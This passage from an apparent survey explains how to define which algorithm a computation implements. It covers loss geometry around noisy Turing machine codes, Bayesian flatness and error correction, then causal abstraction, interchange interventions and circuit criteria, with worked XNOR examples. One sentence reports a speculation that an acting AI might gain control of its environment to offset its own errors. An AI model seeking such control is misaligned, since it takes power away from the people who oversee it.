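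The language is also small. The number of entries needed for a function is its input size times its output size, so a function on truth values needs 4, a function that transforms such functions needs 16, and one at the next level needs 256. More importantly for identifying algorithms, the language has no copying, so it excludes the repeated reads that gave the three zero programs their different derivatives.

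## Turing machines as minima of a loss function

Cajal's compiler turns a program into fixed weights that don't preserve the program's steps. Murfet and Troiani instead keep the program as it is and place it in a space with slightly faulty versions of it. They define a loss function on this space. Its minima include every program that solves a given task, and its shape near each such program depends on how the program works. Clift and Murfet had earlier worked out how to search such a space for Turing machines by gradient descent, which lowers a loss step by step and is also used to train neural networks.

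### Noisy codes

A Turing machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and an internal state. Its program is a table that gives a symbol to write, a next state, and a move for the head (left, right or stay) for each combination of current state and symbol under the head. For example, a machine that checks whether a string contains an odd number of ones needs two states, "even" and "odd". The row (1, even, 1, odd, right) in its table means that if the head reads 1 in the state "even", the machine writes 1, switches to "odd" and moves right. A machine's code is the list of all the rows in its table.

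Codes are discrete. The fourth entry of that row is either "odd" or "even", so calculus does not apply. Murfet and Troiani therefore let each of the last three entries in a row be a probability distribution. For example, the fourth entry might be "odd" with probability 0.99 and "even" with probability 0.01. The result is a noisy code, and an ordinary code is the special case in which every distribution gives probability 1 to a single value.

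A machine with three symbols (0, 1 and blank) and two states has six rows. Each row has five possible errors: two wrong symbols, one wrong state and two wrong moves. The noisy codes for such machines therefore form a 30-dimensional space, and each ordinary code is a corner of it. Near a corner, the coordinates w₁ to w₃₀ are the probabilities of the 30 possible errors, and all of them are zero at the corner.

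A universal machine runs these codes. It keeps the code on one tape and the simulated machine's tape and state on two others. To simulate one step, it goes through the code's rows and compares the first two entries of each with the current symbol and state. When a row matches, it copies that row's last three entries to a fourth tape, and at the end of the pass it carries out the copied instruction. With six rows, simulating one step takes 65 steps of the universal machine. If the code is noisy, the universal machine follows the sampling rule from the Sweedler semantics and draws a fresh sample at every use.

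The samples must be independent all the way back to the code. Suppose the universal machine is simulating the second step and compares the current state with row 4. The first step produced that state, so the machine recomputes it from a fresh sample of the code. It then recomputes the state from another fresh sample to compare it with row 5. With six rows and two simulated steps, eight separate paths lead from a next-state entry to the final state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns of error in that one entry.

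Only the last three entries of a row are noisy, while the first two entries and the input are exact. After a fixed number t of simulated steps, the universal machine has some probability of ending in each state, and the final state is its output. Murfet and Troiani still regard ordinary codes as the real explanations of the data. The noise represents the small chance of a misread in any actual run.

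### The loss near a correct program

A task consists of a finite set of inputs and a correct answer, 0 or 1, for each. Let P(x, w) be the probability that the noisy code w gives a wrong answer on input x. The loss is the average of its square,

H(w) = E[P(x, w)²],

where E averages over the inputs according to how often each occurs. H is never negative, and it is zero at any code that always answers correctly. Every ordinary Turing machine that solves the task is therefore a minimum of H.

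Statisticians would normally use a different loss, L(w), the average of −log of the probability the code assigns to the correct answer. Murfet and Troiani prefer H because it is a polynomial. To connect the two, they mix every output with a tiny share of a fair coin toss, so that no answer has probability zero. Near a correct code, L minus its minimum then lies between two positive multiples of H, so L and H are flat to second order in the same directions.

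The influence function gᵢ(x) is the rate at which P(x, w) grows as the probability of a type i error rises from zero. Because the simulation is a plain proof for each fixed t, this rate equals the number of error syndromes that contain exactly one error, of type i, and lead to a wrong answer on x.

The second derivatives of H follow in two steps. The derivative of P² with respect to wᵢ is 2P · ∂P/∂wᵢ, which is zero at a correct code because P is zero there. Differentiating again, with respect to wⱼ, gives

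2 · ∂P/∂wᵢ · ∂P/∂wⱼ + 2P · ∂²P/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ.

The second term also contains P and vanishes. The average of what remains is

∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = 2E[gᵢgⱼ].

The table of all these numbers is the Hessian, which describes how H curves around the code.

If the odd-or-even machine starts in the state "even" and runs for one step on a single digit, it uses only the row (1, even, 1, odd, right) on input 1 and only the row (0, even, 0, even, right) on input 0. The answer is wrong exactly when the next-state entry in that row is wrong. If these two errors have probabilities a and b, and the inputs 0 and 1 are equally likely, then H = ½a² + ½b². The influence function of each error is 1 on one input and 0 on the other, so the Hessian has a 1 on the diagonal for each error and 0 in the off-diagonal entries between them. The other 28 directions are completely flat, because the machine either never reaches those entries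 or stops before it can use their results.

A direction can also be flat to second order even when errors affect the answers, provided that some combination of their effects cancels on every input. The number of curved directions equals the number of linearly independent influence functions, so all directions curve only if no error's effect is a linear combination of the effects of the others.

An influence function has one number per input, so there can't be more independent influence functions than inputs. With 30 directions and six inputs, at least 24 dimensions are flat to second order for any machine. Some of the flatness of H therefore comes from the small number of inputs rather than the program.

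Higher derivatives depend on counts of syndromes with several errors. For each combination of errors s, let Aˢ(x) be the number of syndromes with exactly those errors that give a wrong answer on x. Murfet and Troiani prove that every derivative of H at a correct code is a weighted sum of averages of the form E[AˢAᵗ]. The weights depend on the universal machine and the number of steps, and only the averages depend on the program. The error counts therefore determine the Taylor series of H at the code, and since H is a polynomial, they determine H everywhere.

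### Flatness and probability

The shape of the loss matters when inferring a program from examples. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes how this shape affects inference for models whose loss has flat directions at its minima. *Geometric Perspectives on Program Synthesis and Semantics* (Waring, 2021) applies the theory to programs on the tape of a Turing machine.

Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible codes, and updates it with data to get a posterior. After n examples, the posterior weight of a code w is its prior weight times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ is the average loss on those examples. In a continuous space a single code has probability zero, so we compare small neighbourhoods of codes instead. Two correct machines have the same loss, but one may have more low-loss codes nearby, in which case its neighbourhood gets more of the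 posterior probability.

The local learning coefficient λ measures how many codes near a minimum have almost the same loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby codes whose loss is within ε of the minimum scales as ε to the power λ, up to logarithmic factors, so a smaller λ means a larger volume.

Two of the one-bit programs from the discussion of derivatives illustrate this. Their input, whose correct value is 0, is treated here as the single noisy entry of a code, with error probability w. "x XOR x" fails with probability 2w(1 − w), so its H is close to 4w² and stays below ε = 0.0001 up to about w = 0.005. The program that returns the majority of three reads fails with probability 3w² − 2w³, so its H is close to 9w⁴ and stays below the same ε up to about w = 0.058. The limit on w scales as the square root of ε for XOR and as the fourth root for the majority, so λ is 1/2 and 1/4 respectively.

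If H curves quadratically in d directions and is flat in all others, λ is d/2. At the one-step odd-or-even machine, H curves in two directions, so λ = 1. If H curved in all 30 directions, λ would be 15.

Watanabe's formula turns λ into a probability. The free energy of a neighbourhood is minus the logarithm of its total posterior weight (before dividing by the total over all codes), so a lower free energy means a higher probability. For large n it is approximately

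nLₙ + λ log n,

with Lₙ taken at the centre of the neighbourhood. Suppose two exact solutions have λ = 2 and λ = 3, and there are 1,000 examples. The term nLₙ is the same for both. Their free energies differ by log 1,000, so the first solution is favoured by about 1,000 to 1. With a million examples, the odds would be a million to 1.

These odds leave out constants and terms that grow like log log n. Adding log log n to the free energy changes the odds by a factor of log n, which is about 7 for 1,000 examples. Murfet and Troiani expect such lower-order terms to matter when inferring programs and describe λ as a starting point for the theory.

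A wrong program can also be favoured for a while. Suppose its loss per example is 0.001 higher than the correct program's, but its λ is 1 lower. After 1,000 examples, its total loss is only 1 higher, while its λ log n is 6.9 lower, so it is favoured by about 370 to 1. After 20,000 examples, its total loss is 20 higher and its λ log n is 9.9 lower, so the correct program is favoured by about 24,000 to 1. The switch between programs can be fairly abrupt, even though the data arrive steadily.

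### Structural Bayesianism

Murfet and Troiani use the name structural Bayesianism for the view that Bayesian inference can favour one internal structure over another when both make the same predictions. They write that the posterior concentrates on "programs that not only predict well but predict properly".

If the only candidates are ordinary programs, data can't distinguish two that agree on every example. Two programs that both fit perfectly keep the odds that the prior gave them, however many examples arrive. With noisy codes, data can favour one of them, because the two programs' neighbours make different predictions. Each new example rules out more of the neighbours, and does so faster around the program that is more sensitive to errors, so the odds in favour of the less sensitive program grow as a power of n. One could still count this preference as part of the prior, since it comes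 from the choice of noise and from how the prior spreads over noisy codes. But unlike a fixed preference for certain programs, it also depends, through λ, on which inputs occur and how often.

It also differs from a preference for short programs. *Simple versus Short*, a 2024 forum post in which Murfet first set out part of this theory, criticises the common belief that Bayesian inference favours simplicity, meaning a short description. The belief is partly right, because an entry that the program never uses adds nothing to λ. If every entry in use added the maximum of 1/2, 2λ would equal the number of entries in use. But an entry can add less if the program tolerates errors in it. Two codes of equal length that fit the data equally well can therefore get very different probabilities.

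Neural networks have many flat directions too, so singular learning theory applies to them, at least as a theory of Bayesian inference. Gradient descent instead follows one path through the space of weights, and the post acknowledges that nobody understands how the solutions it tends to reach relate to those that Bayesian inference makes most probable.

### Separate control paths

Suppose a machine first sorts its inputs into two groups and then uses different rows of its code for each group. The possible errors fall into three blocks, one for each group's rows and one for the sorting rows. A single error in the rows for group 1 can't change the answer on an input from group 2, because the machine never uses those rows for it. So if error i is in group 1's block and error j is in group 2's, at least one of gᵢ(x) and gⱼ(x) is zero for every input x. Their product is always zero, and so is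 2E[gᵢgⱼ]. The Hessian then has this form:

| | Group 1's rows | Group 2's rows | Sorting rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1's rows** | may be non-zero | 0 | may be non-zero |
| **Group 2's rows** | 0 | may be non-zero | may be non-zero |
| **Sorting rows** | may be non-zero | may be non-zero | may be non-zero |

Murfet and Troiani call the zero blocks the geometric signature of control flow, but a zero block can have other causes. Influence functions are counts and never negative, so E[gᵢgⱼ] is zero exactly when no input is sensitive to both errors. This happens when the two entries are used on separate paths, but also when the machine never uses one of them, or uses it but recovers from any single error in it. Someone who found a zero block without knowing the program would have to rule out the last two causes before inferring separate paths.

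The zeros also depend on the coordinates. In coordinates that mix errors from both groups, the zero blocks would generally disappear, but λ and the number of curved directions would stay the same.

### Correcting errors

John von Neumann showed in the 1950s that a machine built from unreliable parts can compute reliably if it repeats each step several times and takes a majority vote. A program that corrects errors while it runs has a flatter loss. Murfet and Troiani make this precise with a bound on λ.

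Suppose we allow only errors in a chosen set of d directions, and the program still gives the right answer on every input whenever a run contains at most C of these errors. A syndrome with k errors has a probability of order wᵏ, so P has no terms of order C or lower. H averages the square of P, so it has no terms below order 2(C + 1).

The bound on λ then follows from a volume argument. Within a distance r of the code, H is at most a constant times r to the power 2(C + 1). It therefore stays below ε out to a distance proportional to ε^(1/(2(C + 1))). In d dimensions, a region of that radius has a volume proportional to ε^(d/(2(C + 1))). The set of good codes is at least this large, so

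λ ≤ d/(2(C + 1)).

With 20 allowed directions, the bound is 10 if the program corrects no errors, 5 if it corrects any single error, and 2 if it corrects any four errors. The majority of three reads has d = 1 and C = 1, so the bound is 1/4, which equals its actual value.

The bound is useful only when the set of allowed errors leaves out those the program can't correct. The answer is the state that the simulated machine writes in its last step, so no later step can repair an error in that write. If every error is allowed, then no program can correct all single errors, so C is always 0 and the bound is just d/2, which holds for every exact solution.

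*Simple versus Short* avoids this problem by adding noise to one symbol of the code at a time and keeping the others exact. It shows that if the program recovers from any single error in that symbol, the loss is at least cubic in the error probability, so the symbol adds at most 1/3 to λ instead of 1/2. The bound in Murfet and Troiani lowers this to 1/4 and covers many noisy symbols at once, but it applies to the model that contains only the allowed errors. In the full model, each direction left out can add up to 1/2 to λ. If a program corrects single errors in 20 directions and none in the other 10, its full λ is at most 5 + 5 = 10, compared with a general maximum of 15.

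Inference doesn't necessarily favour programs with error correction. The code that takes the majority vote is also subject to errors, and it uses entries that would otherwise be idle and add nothing to λ. Majority voting seems to help if one assumes that the voting itself never fails, but that assumption leaves out the main difficulty. Whether error correction can lower λ by more than it adds is an open question for Turing machines. Murfet and Troiani consider it important because the answer affects what kind of program the posterior favours.

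The post also suggests a possible case of error correction in neural networks. Researchers have found "backup heads" in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. These components take over when another component fails. The post further speculates that an AI system that acts in an environment could reduce the effect of its own errors by gaining control of that environment, which might let it use a simpler policy. That would link simplicity to goal-directed behaviour. The post gives no proof or experiment for either suggestion.

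### Choices behind the geometry

All these results depend on the choice of universal machine, because a different one would give the same code a different loss function. Murfet and Troiani accept this, arguing that internal structure belongs to the process of running a code rather than to the code itself, and that this process differs between universal machines.

Murfet and Troiani illustrate this with a universal machine that recognises a certain part of a program, skips it, and looks up the result in a built-in table. Errors in the skipped part have no effect, so H is flat in those directions and contains no information about how that part works. This resembles Putnam's rock, since the work has moved from the system under study into the apparatus for interpreting it. Excluding machines with such tables would still leave many that give different geometries. The length of the shortest program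 for a given output also depends on the universal machine, but only up to a constant. Murfet and Troiani think something similar might hold for parts of the geometry, though they know of no theory that establishes this, or even what exactly it should establish.

This objection is weaker for neural networks. A network's weights correspond to the code, and its architecture, which determines how the weights act on an input, corresponds to the universal machine. The architecture is part of the network, so researchers studying the network can't choose it. Murfet and Troiani draw the parallel between weights and noisy entries, but their theorems about error syndromes concern only Turing machines.

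How the noise enters is also a choice. For example, one could draw a complete code at the start of each run and use it throughout. The loss would then depend on which altered programs fail, but not on which of the many reads made the difference. Murfet and Troiani expect most ways of filling the space between codes to reveal little more than which entries a program uses. They regard their construction as special because its derivatives have an exact meaning in terms of the run. As with the derivative, a different encoding in linear logic could change the result, and one could list the computation paths by hand instead.

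They also acknowledge that fixing the number of steps is a limitation. A program that normally stops after ten steps may run forever after a misread, so the loss can keep changing as t increases, even after every correct run has ended.

### How the theory meets the five requirements

Loss geometry can distinguish algorithms that compute the same function. For example, "x XOR x" and "if x then 0 else x" both always return 0, but their losses are close to 4w² and w² respectively. Two programs may have the same error counts, though, and then loss geometry doesn't distinguish them. Many more programs share the same λ than share the same full shape of H. Any two exact solutions with two bowl-shaped directions and no others have λ = 1, whatever those directions represent.

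The theory also leaves little room for arbitrary interpretations. Once the universal machine, the task and the number of steps are fixed, each code has exactly one loss function around it, and nobody has to match physical states to steps of an algorithm. But this depends on starting from a known program. The theory has no procedure for recovering a program from the shape of a loss, so it can support the claim that two solutions differ in structure more easily than the claim that a network implements mergesort. There is also no independent definition of a program's internal structure to compare the geometry with, so Murfet and Troiani rely on examples such as control flow and error correction.

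For Turing machines, the theory doesn't meet the requirement about encoding choices, since it depends on which universal machine is used. For a network with a given architecture, the main remaining choice is the coordinates, which affect individual entries of the Hessian but not λ.

Measuring λ looks more promising than counting syndromes, which is feasible only for tiny machines because the number of patterns doubles with every read of a two-valued entry. Since λ depends only on the loss and the prior, one can try to estimate it for a trained network without knowing any program.

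The theory is weakest at predicting what a program does on new inputs, because H averages only over the inputs in the task. If the task includes only positive numbers, the loss around the looping program for the sum from 1 to n may well differ from the loss around the formula, but neither loss can be used to determine what its program returns for −3. The theory can help indirectly by showing which of several solutions is more probable, if someone already knows what each would do on the new input. Even then, the probabilities come from Bayesian inference, and a network trained by gradient descent may not follow them.

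## Definitions by intervention: causal abstraction and circuits

The shape of a loss function can help show that two solutions differ in structure, but it doesn't identify the algorithm behind either. In causal abstraction, a researcher first writes down a simple model of the algorithm the network might implement, then checks whether changes inside the network have the effects the model predicts. Research on circuits uses similar experiments for the narrower purpose of finding which of the network's components a behaviour depends on.

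### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and mechanisms that compute each variable's value from the values of others. Geiger and colleagues write the three-step comparison procedure as a causal model with seven variables. The inputs A₁ to A₄ are each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match and 0 if they differ, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and C does the same for B₁ and B₂. Each of these three mechanisms is an XNOR gate. A neural network is also a causal model, with one variable for each unit, and so is a Turing machine, with one for each square of tape.

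If no variable depends on itself, directly or through other variables, we can run the model by starting with the inputs and computing the remaining values in order. Run(M) is the complete list of values from running model M.

A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we set B₂ to 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, and C uses the 1. An interchange intervention is a hard intervention that takes its constant from another run. We run the model on a "source" input and record a variable's value, then run it on a "base" input with the variable fixed at the recorded value.

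Many researchers call this activation patching when the model is a neural network. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, illustrate it with a language model that completes "The capital of Germany is". Suppose we replace one component's activation with the one from a run on "The capital of France is", and the answer changes from "Berlin" to "Paris". That component then carries information that the answer depends on. Being able to decode the country from an activation would not show this, since the rest of the network might not use that information.

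### When a network matches an algorithm

Let L be the network and H the algorithm, both written as causal models. To compare them we need two translations. The map τ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the algorithm, and the map ω turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers, where Lᵢ is the network after the intervention. On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the final state. On the right, we translate the intervention first, carry it out on the algorithm and run that. Both routes must lead to the same state. Choosing an input also counts as an intervention, so the condition includes ordinary runs.

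Constructive abstraction further restricts the maps. Each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, the groups may not overlap, and a separate map for each group translates its values. Some network variables may belong to no group. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) show in *Causal Abstraction* that every such matching can be broken down into three operations: dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values into one. The requirement of separate groups resembles Chalmers's requirement of separate physical regions.

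### The XNOR network by hand

In the first layer of the small comparison network, the units max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁) compare the first two inputs, and another pair compares the last two. Let p be the sum of the first pair and q the sum of the second. With inputs of 0 and 1, p is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 if they match, and q does the same for x₃ and x₄. The four units of the second layer compute max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output weights are 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so the output is

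max(0, |p − q| − 0.99p − 0.99q).

An output of 0 means the two comparisons agree, and a positive output means they disagree. The last two weights have to be negative. If they were +0.99, two unequal pairs would give 1.98, which wrongly means "disagree". With −0.99, the sum is −1.98, which the final max turns into 0.

We match the network with the algorithm by assigning the first pair of units to B₁, the second pair to B₂ and the output to C, and dropping the second layer. A pair of units stands for "match" when both are 0 and for "differ" when one of them is 1. We can then copy the values of the first pair of units from a source run into a base run.

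| Run | First pair | Second pair | Second layer | Output | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, input (1, 1, 0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Source, input (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.01 | 0 |
| Base with the source's first pair | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm predicts this result. B₁ is 0 in the source run and B₂ is 0 in the base run, so they match and C should be 1. Neither ordinary run gives this answer, so the intervention can't simply have copied the source's output. Each pair of units has only three possible values on inputs of 0 and 1, and the prediction holds for all nine combinations.

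The same experiment counts against a rival algorithm that computes the same function by comparing x₁ with x₃, then x₂ with x₄, and then the two results. If the first pair of units encoded whether x₁ matches x₃, it would encode "differ" in both the base run and the source run, so copying it should not change the answer, but it does.

No other hidden units can represent that comparison either. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) produce identical activations in both hidden layers, although x₁ matches x₃ only in the first input. An algorithm that counts the ones also fails, because these identical activations would have to represent counts of both 0 and 2. So there is a precise sense in which the natural reading of the weights is right and these two alternatives are wrong.

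The translation has to be undefined for some states. No input makes both units of a pair 1, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive. If we force the first pair to (1, 1) while the second is (0, 0), p becomes 2 and the output is 0.02, which means "disagree". A map that only checked whether the two units are equal would translate (1, 1) as "match" and predict the opposite. Constructive abstraction therefore requires correct behaviour when values that occur on actual inputs are combined in new ways, but not for values that never occur.

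### Variables that share units

In trained networks, one unit often contributes to several variables, so there may be no separate group of units for each variable. The theory handles this by first translating the network into a different set of variables. Geiger and colleagues give the example of treating a whole-number variable as a row of digits. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, and then setting the hundreds digit to 1 gives 197. The order of the two changes does not matter, and setting the same digit again overrides the earlier change. Hard interventions on separate variables have these two properties, and any intervention on a translated variable must have them too.

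*Causal Abstraction* also contains a small model in which the translation is a rotation. The model computes "x₁ and x₂" after rotating its two inputs by 20 degrees. The input (0, 1) becomes the activations (0.34, 0.94), and (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34). The model outputs 1 if undoing the rotation gives two numbers that add up to 2.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying x₁ from the source should give "1 and 1", so the output should be 1. But if we copy only the first activation, we get (0.94, 0.94). Undoing the rotation then gives two numbers that add up to about 1.77, and the output stays at 0. If we undo the rotation first, replace the first coordinate with the source's, and rotate back, the output is 1.

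Geiger and colleagues define a network as implementing an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network after some translation from an allowed class. The definition doesn't specify the class, which might contain only rotations, all reversible linear maps, or every reversible map.

### Measuring an imperfect match

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm exactly, so researchers use a graded version of the condition. This requires choosing how to measure the difference between two states, how often to try each intervention, and how to summarise the results in one number. The most common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are always the same input, this is ordinary accuracy.

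The number should be compared with a baseline. Suppose someone assigns B₁ to units that have no effect on the output, and tests the match with random inputs of 0 and 1. Copying those units' values from one run into the other never changes the network's answer. The algorithm predicts no change whenever B₁ has the same value in both runs, which happens half the time. A network that always answers correctly therefore scores 50% with a worthless match.

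An imperfect score also leaves open which algorithm to attribute to the network. Suppose a network treats one unequal pair as equal but otherwise matches the comparison procedure perfectly. Strictly, it implements a different algorithm with that exception built in. Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm may still give the better explanation, and that calling the exception an error requires treating the simpler algorithm as the standard.

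*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a good rotation automatically. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
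2. Copy the coordinates assigned to a variable from the source to the base, rotate back, and run the rest of the network.
3. Run the algorithm with the corresponding intervention and compare the two outputs.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the difference.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the procedure as activation patching in a transformed basis, followed by a test on new pairs of inputs. On both tasks in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, the learned rotations did at least as well as the best match between variables and separate groups of units, even where an exhaustive search found that match. One rotation reached 100% accuracy.

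Researchers still had to search by hand for the number of coordinates each variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number together with the rotation, and applies the method to the language model Alpaca. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses distributed alignment search to study how the language model Llama reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, and concludes that Llama does ordinary base-10 addition.

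These methods can only test algorithms that someone has already thought of. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the strategy "what-then-where" because researchers specify the algorithm first and then look for it in the network. According to *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), existing methods typically need the whole algorithm in executable form because they run it to get the predicted outputs. Researchers can't supply such an algorithm if they suspect that a network represents a certain concept but don't know what the network does with it.

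### Circuits

Circuit research usually starts by locating the components responsible for a behaviour. Millière and Buckner describe a network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose arrows show which components feed into which. A circuit is a part of this graph that carries out a particular behaviour. In a language model, the nodes are often attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another.

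Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablating everything outside it, which means replacing the activations there with values that carry no useful information about the input. These values may be zeros, averages over many inputs, or, in resampling, the activations from a randomly chosen input.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) set out three criteria in a study of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average margin by which the model scores the right name above the wrong one.

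- **Faithfulness:** F(C) is close to F(M), so the circuit alone behaves like the whole model.
- **Completeness:** for every subset K of the circuit, removing K has a similar effect on the circuit and on the whole model, so F(C∖K) is close to F(M∖K).
- **Minimality:** for every component v of the circuit, there is a set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's margin substantially.

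The completeness criterion is meant to catch circuits that leave out backup components. Suppose a head outside the circuit takes over when a head inside it fails. The circuit may work perfectly on its own, but removing the head inside it will damage the circuit much more than the whole model, which still has the backup. A circuit with 20 heads has over a million subsets, so researchers can't try removing each one and must search for those most likely to reveal such a difference.

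Minimality uses the extra set K because components can also duplicate each other inside the circuit. Three of the GPT-2 heads detect that a name has occurred before. With two removed, the circuit's margin is 1.90, and removing the third lowers it to 0.60. Removing that head alone could have had a much smaller effect, with the other two still in place. Two "negative" heads work against the right answer, and when one is already removed, removing the other raises the margin from 3.27 to 4.07. They belong in the circuit because the aim is to explain what the model does, including what worsens its performance.

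The criteria can conflict with the wish for a small circuit that performs well. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a language model learns a task from labelled examples in its prompt. With symbols as labels and resampling as the ablation, the intact model's margin is 0.55. A circuit of 79 heads falls 0.28 short of this, while a random set of about the same size falls 0.65 short, hardly better than keeping no heads. An enlarged circuit of 189 heads exceeds the intact model's margin by 0.89. If faithfulness means closeness to the intact model, the enlarged circuit is much less faithful than the smaller one, even though it does the task better. The same is true with rare labels, where the smaller circuit falls 0.47 short and the enlarged one exceeds the intact model by 1.26. The paper says that its account departs from a sparse circuit in minimality.

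### What a circuit leaves out

None of the three criteria concerns what a component's values mean. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues make this explicit by expressing circuit analysis as a causal abstraction with only three variables: the input, the output, and a switch that records whether the rest of the network has been ablated. The output is the whole network's output when the switch is off, and must still show the behaviour in question when the switch is on. The circuit passes if the network matches this model. No variable stands for an intermediate result, so the abstraction contains no steps of an algorithm.

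The XNOR network shows that a list of the hidden units in a circuit can fail to determine the algorithm. On inputs of 0 and 1, we can set the last two units of the second layer to zero and always get the right answer, because |p − q| is positive exactly when the two comparisons give different results. The other six hidden units form a circuit, and all six are necessary. If we rewire the inputs so that the first pair of units compares x₁ with x₃ and the second pair compares x₂ with x₄, the same six units form the circuit, but the network now implements the rival algorithm. Interchange interventions do distinguish the two algorithms.

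The circuit also depends on the inputs used to find it. If the inputs can be any numbers, they can include the pairs (0, 1) and (0, 3), which are both unequal, so the comparisons agree. Here p = 1 and q = 3, and the full network correctly outputs 0 because 2 − 0.99 × 4 is negative, but the circuit outputs 2, which means "disagree". The two units that seemed unnecessary let the network handle unequal pairs whose differences have different sizes.

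Researchers usually describe what a circuit's components do, as well as listing them. In the GPT-2 study, labels such as "name mover" describe what each head supposedly does. These descriptions need separate evidence, because a circuit with wrong labels would pass the three criteria just as well. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes an interpretation, defined as a much smaller causal graph that explains the network, from an implementation, defined as the set of all circuits that share an interpretation.

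Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests a circuit together with a hypothesis about what its parts compute. The hypothesis assigns network components to variables of an algorithm. The test then replaces the input to every connection in the network, following two rules:

- If a connection shouldn't matter according to the hypothesis, its value comes from a randomly chosen input.
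- If a connection should matter, its value comes from a random input that gives the relevant variable of the algorithm the same value as the original input does.

The procedure works backwards from the output, applying these rules at each earlier component. If the hypothesis is right, the replacements should make no difference, so the score is the share of the network's performance that remains after them.

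Suppose we hypothesize that the first pair of units in the XNOR network stands for "x₁ matches x₂", and the input is (1, 1, 0, 1). We may replace the pair's activations with those from any input whose first two values match. Those activations are always (0, 0), so nothing changes. If we instead hypothesize that the pair stands for "x₁ matches x₃", we may use activations from (1, 0, 0, 0), because x₁ and x₃ differ in both inputs. The pair becomes (1, 0) and the answer flips, which counts against the hypothesis.

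Causal scrubbing is a weaker test than a full comparison with the algorithm. As Geiger and colleagues point out, it uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs and never intervenes on it. A good score shows that the behaviour survives swaps between values that are supposed to be equivalent, but not that changing a variable to a different value has the predicted effect, which interchange interventions test.

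### Which translations should count?

A full comparison can still be too easy to pass if the translation is unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues give an example with two internal variables. D₁ records whether the first two inputs match. D₂ holds the final answer, computed from all four inputs in one step, and the output copies it. Changing D₁ doesn't affect the output, so this machine doesn't seem to combine two comparisons.

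A reversible translation still turns it into the comparison algorithm. Let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 exactly when D₁ and D₂ match. In ordinary runs, B₂ records whether the last two inputs match, as the algorithm requires. But to imitate setting B₁ to 0, we have to fix D₁ at 0 and give D₂ a new mechanism that tests whether the last two inputs differ. Much of the algorithm's structure now comes from the intervention instead of the machine. If there are no limits on such translations, Putnam's conclusion again applies to neural networks.

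Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for their minimal notion of implementation because even a contrived translation gives correct control over the system. It specifies an operation for every change to the algorithm, and the operation has the predicted effect. They can't see what more anyone could ask for if the only goal were to explain one fixed pairing of inputs with outputs in one system at one time.

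But people see only a small sample of a system's behaviour, and they nearly always want to know what it will do on other inputs or after further training. Geiger and colleagues therefore distinguish between a system implementing an algorithm and being explained by it. For an explanation to generalise, the translation must use the system's native representations, so that new inputs produce the right internal values without a new translation.

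They illustrate this with a child who can judge whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation. If the child uses the comparison procedure and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also succeed with shapes and arrows. Failure would show that the internal state stood for sameness of faces at most, not sameness in general.

The XNOR network fails a test of this kind. On the input (200, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the comparison procedure gives "agree". But p = 200 and q = 1, so the network's output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which means "disagree". A perfect match on inputs of 0 and 1, even with a very simple translation, doesn't guarantee the right prediction for other numbers.

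The most common proposal is to restrict translations to linear maps. This has some support, since later parts of a network can easily read information that lies along a direction in its activations. Geiger and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and co-workers, in which variables found with linear translations helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences have learned clearly non-linear codes, so a strict linear rule would miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model with a non-linear causal variable, and they expect the right restriction to depend on the type of system and the task.

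This answer makes the triviality argument less damaging but doesn't refute it. The second requirement, that a definition exclude arbitrary algorithms, still depends on which translations are allowed, and the theory doesn't specify that. A researcher can test a choice of translations, though, by fixing the class in advance, finding a translation on some inputs, and checking whether it works on others. If it works only on the inputs used to find it, the claimed algorithm also fails the fifth requirement.

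### Changing a state or changing the code

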